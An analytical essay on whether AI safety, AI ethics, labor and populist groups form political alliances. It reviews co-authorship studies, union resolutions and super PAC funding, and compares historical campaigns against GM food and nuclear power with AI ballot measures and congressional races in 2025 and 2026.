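His point about changing demands was stronger in September 2025 than it is now. He wrote that the safety camp had no policy goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union. Seven weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published its call to ban superintelligence, a goal that is at least as ambitious and does not go out of date when a company finds a cheaper way to train a model.

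Others in the camp worry that their prospective allies are misinformed. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation, and gave the water use of data centers as an example. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, answers this objection well. It argues that corrections about data centers may be accurate, but to people who live near one they sound like experts calling them stupid, and they don't address the complaint that the company does not care what happens to the town.

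### The fear of partisanship

Many safety advocates would rather have modest support from both parties than enthusiastic support from one. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which does want a broad movement, told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that AI's critics had to avoid this "at all costs". In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the same forum for effective altruists, a left-wing safety advocate called polarization almost inevitable and said it would put the cause in serious trouble. The advocate wanted to interest conservatives but did not want to pretend to be one.

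Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same event, which is evidence against that prediction so far, though two speakers cannot show how their parties will vote. Avoiding the left also has drawbacks. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a post about whether the camp should take on other issues, argued that safety-minded people had been "allergic to the left" and had therefore gone to work for the leading laboratories, where they helped start the race they feared. The commenter thought left-wing company might have made them warier of the profit motive, but also thought the camp was right to hesitate now, because much of the left believes AI is a scam that does not work.

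That belief is a real obstacle and part of what separates the safety camp from Gebru. People who think AI barely works can support the same lawsuit as people who think it may soon escape control, but they will have trouble agreeing on what to say in a speech.

### Anger without an outlet

The opposing argument starts from the fact that people are already angry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the spring of 2026 after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house, holds that the safety camp had frightened people without giving them anything to do. For years its members had preferred long technical posts and private meetings with officials, and lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals had filled the gap. An organized movement would at least offer people meetings, demands and a chance of winning something.

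Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another and that organized constituencies would shape the result. If the safety camp stayed out of politics, he said, the law would not address its concerns. He sees problems with jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers as symptoms of the unaccountable power of the investors and executives behind AI. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, said campaigners had to take "side roads" to reach their destination.

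Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy concludes from such results that the safety camp needs allies to get existential risk on the agenda. Leicht infers that those allies would push it off again once a bill is under negotiation. The poll doesn't show who is right, because that depends on how much the safety camp could offer its partners and whether it could block a bill that left out existential risk.

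Insider work has a mixed record. According to Transformer's earlier article, safety advocates with access to officials helped secure President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Trump then rescinded the order, and European governments moved to weaken and delay the act. Such access is less useful after an election, when the officials who granted it have gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long regarded mass persuasion as a distraction, have turned to public campaigning, and in February 2026 they met Sanders in Berkeley.

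The claim that organization prevents violence is less well supported. Transformer notes that decades of climate campaigning, much of it apocalyptic, did not produce the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. That is a single comparison, and it is weak evidence about how people who believe they have only a few years left would act.

A newer version of the argument comes from the left. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) told the safety camp that it was already fighting corporate power, whether it liked this or not. Any law that greatly reduced the risk of extinction would also reduce the companies' profits, so the companies, Anthropic included, would oppose it. themayadecline concluded that safety advocates should learn from the populist left and labor, who have the most practice at such fights. The argument works well for a ban or a pause, but it is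 less convincing for the transparency rules and whistleblower protections that the camp has mostly pursued, since companies can accept those and sometimes support them.

### Who writes papers with whom

Much of this dispute assumes that the safety and ethics camps are separate. Researchers have tried to measure this separation in two studies of academic papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who wrote papers together. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, covering 2020 to 2025, and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. A language model then discarded the irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

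Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by its total number of matches, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. About 45 percent of the papers were pure safety, about 45 percent were pure ethics, and fewer than 10 percent had terms from both lists. They scored people by combining the scores of their papers, then drew a network of everyone with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined people in the same camp. If two camps of similar size had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about half.

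The division is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. A joint paper counts toward the score of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors have similar scores partly because they share papers. For the same reason, someone with only pure safety papers cannot have a co-author with only pure ethics papers. Every link across the divide must involve someone with a mixed record, whom the calculation assigned to one side. People with mixed records make up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network, which is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's description of researchers "exclusively focused" on one field.

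Roytburg and Miller's other headline result concerns the chains of co-authors that link safety researchers to ethics researchers. They found the shortest chains and counted how many passed through the best-connected people. In their summary they say that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the bridging connections, but the figure in their detailed results is for authors. The top 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the chains. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same people, the top 5 percent still lay on 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the few people with many co-authors, who are found in most research networks, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

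Another of Roytburg and Miller's measures is better evidence of distance. When a safety researcher was paired with an ethics researcher, the two could reach each other within five steps in 16.9 percent of cases, compared with an expected 21.5 percent if the labels were random. The gap is smaller than their word "schism" suggests. They also mention broad support for the 2023 pause as common ground between the fields, which is odd given how Gebru and colleagues received it.

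### How researchers treat the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection, the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales.

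The first scale, engagement, runs from never mentioning the other field to making it the central topic. The second, integration, runs from working entirely within one field, or treating the other only as an opponent, to building a framework that serves both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a score of 3 or 4 as high and anything less as low, which gave them four combinations across the two scales. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

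| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The study classes 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged, including about a third of the safety papers and a fifth of the ethics papers that mentioned the other field only in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. An engineer who writes about protecting an image classifier from noisy data has no particular reason to discuss racial bias in sentencing, so leaving it out is not a refusal to engage.

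The three rare categories are less certain than the large one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first placed in a rare category. Their agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons justified. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were.

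Even so, the difference between the fields is consistent with their public quarrel. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to challenge the other field, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control assume systems that work better than the ones in use. Safety papers were more likely to include ethical concerns, though often without discussing what ethics researchers had said about them.

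When the fields meet, they usually discuss whose values an AI system should follow. About 30 percent of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, a subject of one in five disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more joint work on particular problems, such as what a test of an AI model can prove. They do not recommend merging the two communities, and they accept that separate groups may be better at pursuing independent lines of inquiry, a reason for keeping apart that does not depend on hostility.

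Training may explain some of the distance between safety and ethics researchers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from the two fields and interviewed 17 of them. Those with a technical specialty collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to value research with human subjects less. Most participants were recruited through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the survey probably missed the people least interested in meeting.

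All three studies cover researchers and leave out the unions, churches and neighborhood groups that a political alliance would need. People who never write a paper together can also still sign the same statement. In November 2026 Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's work on the ethics of its algorithms, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* alongside Soares and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The signers accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors and the public while it raced to build the technology it warned about.

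## The view that interests decide who allies

The arguments for and against a broad alliance both assume that AI's critics choose their partners by what they believe. A more skeptical view is that circumstances matter more. In this view, people join forces with those they already know when they face a common threat, when they have money and staff to spare, and when the result will protect their jobs or profits, and only afterward do they find a principle that fits the alliance.

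### What gets a coalition started

Sociologists have plenty of evidence for part of this view. Van Dyke and Amos sort the causes of coalitions into five groups, and only one of them, shared ideology or identity, is about beliefs. The other four are personal ties between organizations, how each organization works internally, political threats and opportunities, and resources.

Personal and organizational ties often determine who joins an alliance. When American groups formed the Win Without War coalition against the war in Iraq, their past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organizations joined. A lack of ties can also keep groups out. Feminist organizations in Berlin never supported a strike by day care workers, because they were busy with other issues and had no members close enough to the strikers to argue for supporting it.

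The classic work on threats is Staggenborg's *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986), a study of American groups that supported legal abortion. Van Dyke and Amos report that these groups worked together when they stood to lose something they all valued, such as Medicaid funding for abortions, and also when a victory looked possible. Staggenborg's explanation was partly that supporters give more when they expect a win or fear a loss, so the groups had less reason to compete for donations and could spare some money for a joint campaign.

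Money also helps coalitions last. Unions provided staff and communications that helped the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network last ten years. When that support declined, ideological differences and poor communication helped end the network.

This evidence is uneven. Staggenborg's findings come from one movement in one country. Van Dyke and Amos reviewed dozens of studies, but many of these trace a single coalition or movement. Studies of only the coalitions that formed can show that their members had friends in common, but not how many groups with friends in common never formed a coalition. A survey can include the groups that stayed out. *Coalition work among environmental groups*, which surveyed leaders of these groups, found that organizations were more likely to join coalitions if they had professional leaders with ties to other organizations. But those ties may be a result of coalition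 work as well as a cause.

The research also gives beliefs a larger role than the skeptics do. In 2010 Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke compared a wide range of published cases and found that a coalition needed either compatible ideologies or a threat. Most coalitions grew out of compatible ideologies, and a threat did not unite groups whose ideologies differed deeply.

Feminists and religious conservatives both wanted less pornography in the United States in the 1980s, though they opposed each other on almost everything else. Whittier concluded in *Rethinking Coalitions*, after studying congressional hearings, court briefs and archives, that they did not form a coalition, so their campaign was not the exception it was supposed to be. Their networks did not overlap, they did not agree on an account of the problem, and they took no joint action. Their contact was mostly covert or partial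 because each risked its reputation with its own side.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have approached the question by asking who gains from a law. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle described joining a federal agency in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, companies sometimes feared that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that industry and labor wanted protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and jobs."

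Yandle's example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts down their competitors for a day. Regulators like it because it is easy to administer. He thought such laws were hard to repeal, since two very different groups would vote to keep them.

The bootlegger and the Baptist never have to meet or pool resources, so they are not a coalition. The theory is better at explaining which laws survive than who will work together. Yandle also thought the Baptists mattered, because these schemes worked best when they answered a widespread public concern, and he ended by insisting that people and their ideas make a difference. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by another economist with long government experience, calls the pattern universal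 but finds that the winning moral arguments vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. His Baptists were the missionaries of a moral panic, as SiliconANGLE (2023) put it, and his bootleggers were those who profit from regulation. He argued that the bootleggers win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". In his account, the big banks captured the law and grew much larger. He expected AI regulation to create a cartel in the same way.

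Collin McCune's *The Precautionary Empire* (2025), an article for the same firm, explains how this might happen. A large company can pay lawyers to comply with a complicated rule and a startup can't, so the rule protects the large company. This is the best part of the argument, and it could well be true of some AI laws. The banking example is weaker. McCune blames Dodd-Frank for the closure of more than a thousand community banks, but the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s.

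Andreessen also stretched Yandle's theory, in which the bootlegger profits because the law closes a competitor. He wrote that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too, including people at universities and campaign groups. The same test would make the staff of his own firm's political program bootleggers for the other side. A salary is a reason to check what someone says, but a researcher who warns about AI does not gain customers when a startup closes.

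### What unions ask for

Unions are a good test of the skeptical view because they exist to protect their members' interests. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of principles from October of that year, has eight priorities:

- collective bargaining over new technology, with notice, income support and retraining for workers it displaces
- limits on surveillance and automated management, including human review and a right to appeal
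- consent and payment for the use of creative work
- training programs that unions help to run
- a role for workers in AI research, especially when taxpayers fund it
- transparency, and legal liability for AI systems that cause harm
- strict standards for the AI that governments buy
- protection of civil rights and elections

The federation wants employers' AI systems tested before and during use, a demand similar to the safety camp's. But its principles are about harm to workers and the public from systems already in use or on the way, and contain nothing about superintelligence. At the launch, Lorena Gonzalez of the California Federation of Labor Unions called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", according to the AFL-CIO. The safety camp also uses the word "existential", but Gonzalez went on to promise to fight companies whose systems "harm workers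 without accountability".

At the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026, delegates passed a resolution in which they told politicians to choose between Big Tech's profits and working people. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists the AI demands, which again include limits on workplace surveillance and bargaining over technological change. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that several leaders sided with the building trades against a moratorium on data centers.

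Individual unions adapt the list to their members' work. *Building Power to Win* (2026), from the university professors' union, AAUP, calls for bargaining and regulation to prevent "the unbundling of academic work", among other things. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a convention resolution from AFSCME, the main union of state and local government employees, calls for AI to be a mandatory subject of bargaining and for a tax on the industry to fund retraining and support. It does not oppose building data centers, but it does oppose subsidies for them, which compete for the public money that pays AFSCME's members.

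The teachers' union's position is harder to explain by self-interest. In AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in July 2026, the union asks for bargaining rights and a "tech tax", part of which would go to schools. It also wants to ban companion chatbots for children until at least age 16, limit the carbon emissions and water use of data centers, and prevent the unrestricted use of AI in warfare. Limits on military AI don't protect teaching jobs. A skeptic could reply that passing a resolution commits the union to little and may attract allies, which is true. A better test is what a union will give up to win such a demand when it is bargaining for something else.

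### Who pays for the campaigns

The factions' election money is easier to trace, though not fully traceable. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates. The list of donors below comes mostly from Gage, who drew on federal filings and press reports. The totals are from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and Blavity, which also names some of Leading the Future's smaller backers.

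| Network | Faction | Known backers | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Tech Right | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Anna Brockman, $25 million together; investor Joe Lonsdale; AI company Perplexity | More than $140 million by April 2026 |
| Public First | AI safety | Anthropic, $40 million; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers | More than $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
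| Guardrails Alliance | AI Populists | AI industry employees; the teachers' and professors' unions | About $5 million by its launch in June 2026 |

Leading the Future's main aim is the single federal law that the Tech Right wants, according to Citation Needed. Investors in AI companies have an obvious interest in such a law. But their campaign fits poorly with Andreessen's theory. Strict regulation would supposedly protect established companies such as OpenAI, yet OpenAI's president is helping to pay for the campaign against that regulation.

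Anthropic looks more like a bootlegger. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and a crackdown on "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Both would hold back its Chinese competitors. It also wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including its own. A company might ask for all of this to keep out competitors or because it sincerely feared what it was building. The donations don't show which motive Anthropic has, and AI's critics still quarrel over it.

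Anthropic says its money can fund only public education and policy work, not efforts to elect anyone. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a donor who pays for policy work frees other people's money for elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single quarter.

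Still, Anthropic does not provide all of the network's money. Its first gift was less than a quarter of what Public First Action had raised by the end of June. Another $20 million had arrived in the previous ten days, which the organizers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending against candidates who favored regulation. Staggenborg found a similar pattern among abortion rights groups, whose supporters gave more when they felt threatened.

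The industry raised more money than its opponents but spent less. By November 6, Gage's guide put super PAC spending at $27.9 million for the Tech Right and $44.4 million for the AI safety and populist groups combined. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

The safety and populist groups have also backed the same candidate because they share an opponent. Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 supporting Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York whom Leading the Future opposed, and Public First supported him too. They could do this without pooling their money. A closer alliance may be difficult because Guardrails wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and Public First's largest known donor is an AI company.

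### Convictions that cost money

The interest view doesn't easily explain why people act against their own finances. Some of the AI industry employees who fund Guardrails Alliance presumably own shares in the companies it attacks. Several well-known safety campaigners signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, although the company is the biggest known donor to their side's election network. The view also doesn't easily explain why Timnit Gebru and her co-authors would not join the signers of the 2023 pause letter, with whom they shared some demands and many opponents. One reason may be that ethics and safety researchers rarely work together and so lack the necessary ties. It is hard to tell whether the missing ties or the disagreement came first, because people also tend to make friends with those who agree with them.

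Earlier movements offer clearer cases. The AFL-CIO once put striking factory workers in Mexico in touch with American college students, who had no jobs at stake. The students threatened their universities' contracts with Nike until the company pressed the factory to improve conditions. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union initially kept apart because they disagreed about women's proper role. They began to work together after the suffragists began to argue instead that women had special knowledge to bring to politics. Van Dyke and Amos also list the study behind this example among those that found threats important, so the new argument may not fully explain the alliance.

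Anyone can find an interest behind an alliance after the fact. A safety researcher who fears extinction has an interest in staying alive, but if that counts, no alliance could disprove the theory. The theory is more useful when analysts specify a material interest in advance, such as construction work or a company's share price, and use it to predict what a group will do. It should work best for unions and companies, whose leaders answer to people with money at stake, and worst for groups whose members joined because of a belief.

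How much ideology a coalition's members need to share also depends on how closely they work together. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that groups can form a casual alliance with little shared ideology, but need more when they attend the same meetings and plan events together. A formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands had trouble mobilizing people because its members fought over strategy and framing. On this account, a threat such as federal preemption could be enough to get a teachers' union and a church to oppose the same bill, but not to get them to run an organization together.

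Groups' interests can also change while they work together. In the Wisconsin network, unions and environmental groups gradually took up issues they had never taken a stand on, because they had spent years working with people who cared about those issues.

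## Did broad alliances win more than narrow ones?

Some broad alliances of technology's critics won and others much like them lost, although people who want AI's critics to campaign together generally assume that broad alliances win more often than narrow ones. In most of the victories, an accident, a nervous retailer or an approaching election also helped. Breadth here means the variety of people and organizations in an alliance, not their number, so a few hundred winegrowers, priests and physicists make a broader alliance than fifty thousand students.

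### Modified food in Europe

European greens had questioned genetic engineering since the 1980s, but few people took an interest until 1996. In March of that year, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef, after years of insisting that beef was safe. Modified soybeans from the United States began to arrive the same year, and in February 1997 newspapers reported the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease and cloning were unrelated to the soybeans, but it had become much easier to persuade people that officials could be wrong about food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified crops and food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

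The campaign came to include environmental, consumer and religious groups as well as small farmers. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, first talked about risk and later attacked modified crops as part of its campaign against globalization.

In 1997, several governments banned genetically modified crops that the European Union had already approved. In March 1998 the British supermarket chain Iceland dropped modified ingredients, and by the spring of 1999 other large European chains had done the same, as had manufacturers such as Nestlé and Unilever's British arm. That June, five governments said they would block all new approvals, and the resulting moratorium lasted until 2004.

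Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that a primary reason for this success was the structure of the industry, meaning the economic, organizational and cultural features that can make companies easier or harder for a movement to influence. Monsanto, the best-known seed company, sold to farmers and could survive being unpopular with shoppers. Supermarkets were much more exposed, because they put their own names on the food and their customers could go to a competitor. They also gained very little from seeds that mainly saved farmers money. Once one chain had dropped modified ingredients, the others had to explain why they hadn't.

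If Schurman is right, the campaign mostly needed to make retailers worry, which environmental and consumer groups might have done on their own. Farmers and churches may have helped by making the complaint seem less like a concern of environmentalists alone, but it is hard to say how much.

European institutions also helped. National governments voted on each new crop, so a minority of them could hold up approval for the whole union. When the governments could not agree, committee procedures left the decision to the European Commission. Tiberghien and Papic argue that this exposed how little legitimacy the process had, and created openings for alliances of campaign groups, small member states and eventually a network of regions that declared themselves free of modified crops. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes the campaigners' success to "peculiar circumstances",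 describes it as temporary, and predicts that changes in world farm markets will revive tensions among the allies. A livestock farmer who needs cheap imported feed, for example, has less reason to support a ban than an organic grower.

### The same campaign in the United States

American environmental, consumer and farming groups also campaigned together, and they had their own food scandal. Around the turn of the century, an alliance of these groups revealed that StarLink, a genetically modified corn approved only for animal feed, had got into taco shells. Food companies recalled the products, and StarLink's maker withdrew the seed. But Congress did not pass a moratorium, and farmers kept planting other genetically modified seed.

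The alliances differed much more in their results than in their breadth. In the United States, federal agencies cleared new crops for the whole country, and no group of states could block them as five European governments had. Americans had not recently learned that their officials were wrong about the safety of beef. Many farmers were also already growing modified crops, which by 1999 covered about half of the country's soybean land.

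American campaigners had some farmers on their side, but growers of the main genetically modified crops had a financial reason not to join. If those growers were the allies that mattered, the American alliance may have lost partly because it was too narrow. The comparison shows that having environmentalists, consumers and some farmers on the same side is not enough to win, but it can't prove that breadth is useless.

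### Wyhl and Brokdorf

The 1975 occupation of the reactor site at Wyhl is probably the best example in favor of a broad alliance. On the morning of February 18, about 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site, where construction had just begun. Within an hour they had stopped every machine. When police cleared the site, television showed officers dragging farmers and their wives through the mud. On February 23, between 20,000 and 30,000 people retook the site.

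Scientists and students in nearby Freiburg helped the occupiers, as did French activists from across the Rhine. Some of them had occupied the site of a lead factory on the French side the previous autumn. The occupiers set up a "people's university" that offered more than sixty courses. In March a court lifted the order that had let construction continue during a legal challenge, because the judges doubted that a delay would cause a power shortage. The occupation lasted most of the year and ended with an informal agreement to suspend the work.

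Breadth almost certainly helped here, because winegrowers were hard to dismiss as radicals, especially for a conservative state government that many of them had voted for. But the government also helped to broaden the alliance. According to *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics*, the winegrowers began by defending their livelihoods, then what local people saw as misconduct by officials led them to connect farming with democracy, and the alliance grew.

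Activists tried to repeat Wyhl elsewhere. At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, farmers and students spent three years organizing against a planned reactor, as Science for the People's *ATOMKRAFT—NEIN DANKE* recounts. Construction crews arrived overnight in October 1976 and had fences up by morning. More than 6,000 people came to a demonstration that Saturday, and some 2,000 got over the barbed wire onto the site. The police had learned from Wyhl and did not let them stay. The reactor opened in 1986.

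An alliance of farmers and students won at one site and lost at the other, but the defeat may have had the greater national effect. Kolb finds in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* that Brokdorf made nuclear power a leading national issue. State branches of both parties in the federal government began adopting anti-nuclear positions, and West Germany issued no construction licenses for reactors between July 1977 and July 1982.

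### Institutions, parties and reactors

In comparisons between countries, the movements themselves explain less of the outcome. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) classified France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany by how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well the government could carry out its decisions.

| Country | Outsiders' influence on policy | Government's ability to carry it out | What happened to nuclear power |
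|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | High | High | Parties took up the issue, and after a 1980 referendum parliament capped the number of reactors at twelve |
| United States | High | Low | Lawsuits and new safety rules added delay and cost |
| West Germany | Low | Low | Occupations and lawsuits delayed construction |
| France | Low | High | The government built about as much as it had planned |

In Kitschelt's account, these institutions shaped both the campaigners' methods and their results. Opponents of nuclear power tended to lobby and vote where parties and officials listened to them, and were more likely to occupy sites elsewhere. He notes that student protests in the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in the other two countries, which suggests the pattern was not limited to nuclear power. American and West German campaigners gained mostly by causing delays,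 since no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a reactor's license.

Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and sorting them by two yes-or-no questions leaves out a great deal. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, considered the approach too simple after comparing three of the same countries. Kolb tried to improve on it by studying eighteen countries. For each, he calculated the share of reactors planned before the Chernobyl accident that were abandoned or shut down because of opposition. He then compared these shares with the strength of the movement, public opinion, political institutions and several other possible causes.

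An anti-nuclear movement's strength had no statistically significant relationship with its success. France had one of the strongest movements, but it changed almost nothing. The Dutch movement was only moderately strong, yet the government repeatedly backed away from building more reactors. Open institutions made a difference only among the fourteen countries that already had a nuclear industry or had built a plant. Division among the major parties mattered most. Campaigns also did much better in the four countries where they only had to prevent a nuclear program from starting, probably because governments there had not yet spent much on it.

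Austria shows how much can depend on party politics. Because they expected to win, the governing Social Democrats called a referendum in 1978 on opening the country's first nuclear plant, which was already built. Leading conservatives, whose party was officially neutral, argued for a No vote. Voters rejected the plant by 50.47 to 49.53 percent, and it never opened.

Neither Kitschelt nor Kolb tested breadth. Kolb scored each movement on local resistance and mass mobilization, so a narrow movement with big marches could score the same as a broad one. His study also leaves open why the parties divided. If a movement can split a governing party, as the Brokdorf protests seem to have done, then some of the influence Kolb attributes to divided parties belongs to the movement. An alliance that includes the governing party's own voters should be better at splitting it than one made up of its opponents.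 This is a better argument for breadth than the number of member organizations, but Kolb's figures can't confirm it.

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 is another test, because it frightened people across western Europe at once. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted protests in four countries and found a surge only in West Germany, where a campaign against a reprocessing plant was already under way. In the Netherlands, protests after the accident drew a few dozen people. Yet Dutch campaigners got much of what they wanted with hardly any visible alliance, because the government, which faced an election within weeks, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors.

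Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that victories changed public opinion, not the other way round. In 1978 opponents of nuclear power narrowly outnumbered supporters in France, while supporters were narrowly ahead in Denmark and well ahead in Italy. By 1987 opponents were far ahead in Denmark and Italy, but supporters were slightly ahead in France, where the government had built its reactors anyway. Their argument fits France better than Denmark, where, as Kolb reports, the prime minister shelved nuclear power in 1976 after seeing polls against it. Success can attract support, though. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that protests increased in the United States after companies canceled reactors, because the victory encouraged activists to stay involved. Historians who find that a large, diverse movement opposed a canceled project therefore need to check whether the movement grew before or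 after the cancellation.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

Critics of AI have a much shorter record, and their best-known victory is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to let states keep regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred most state AI laws for ten years. Opponents of the ban included forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, child safety groups, unions and AI safety organizations. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, agreed to a five-year ban with exceptions and then backed out. On July 1 the Senate passed her amendment to remove the ban from the bill.

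The lopsided result exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Once the provision was clearly going to fail, Republicans had no reason to defend it, and even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it. Before then, the outcome had depended on a few Republican votes. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats, so a left-wing alliance of any size would have failed without at least four Republicans.

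This makes the vote the best evidence from AI that breadth helps, if breadth means support in both parties. It is weaker evidence that alliances help, because many of the opponents never worked together. The governors and attorneys general were also defending their states' powers, and might have done the same if the bill had been about something other than AI. The deadline helped the opponents too, because President Trump wanted the budget and tax bill by July 4 and Republican leaders had little reason to risk it over one provision about AI. Supporters of preemption soon tried again by other means.

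### Data centers on the ballot

In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage. The measures were in ten states, with almost twenty in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Gage calls this a victory for both the AI Populists and the MAGA Populists, who opposed the Tech Right on the issue.

The result shows that opposition to data centers extends well beyond one party, but not that an alliance produced the votes. A resident who worries about electricity bills can vote against a data center without having heard of either group of populists, and neighbors can campaign together without a national organization. The measures also didn't come from a random sample of American towns, because people are more likely to start a ballot campaign where they think they can win. But selection alone probably doesn't explain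 a record as one-sided as 40 to 1.

These votes were about particular buildings in particular places, which is a difficulty for anyone planning a broader campaign. They are closer to Wyhl than to a demand to ban superintelligence. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about the technology and how many about the data centers.

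### Candidates and the Democratic wave

The broad strategy appeared to do badly in the congressional elections held on the same day. The AI safety network Public First supported candidates in both parties. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won, but four of the five Republicans she names lost. The AI Populists concentrated on campaigning against candidates they considered too friendly to the industry, and all ten of those candidates lost. The two populist groups counted eleven targets between them because both included Ohio's Republican senator Jon Husted. Leading the Future, the Tech Right's network, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered.

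Most of this could have happened without AI money. Democrats gained more than forty House seats, and nine of the ten people the populists opposed were Republicans. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effects of the money from those of the Democratic wave. Public First's results suggest the wave is the better explanation, because the same network, with broadly the same aims, did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would have to compare these districts with similar ones where AI groups spent nothing.

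Two races are more informative because party and AI policy favored different sides. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as expected from the national swing toward Democrats. In Los Angeles, the populist group Guardrails Alliance opposed a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, who lost despite a very good year for his party. The national swing can't explain his defeat, but a single congressman can lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

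## Do the same groups move from one technology to the next?

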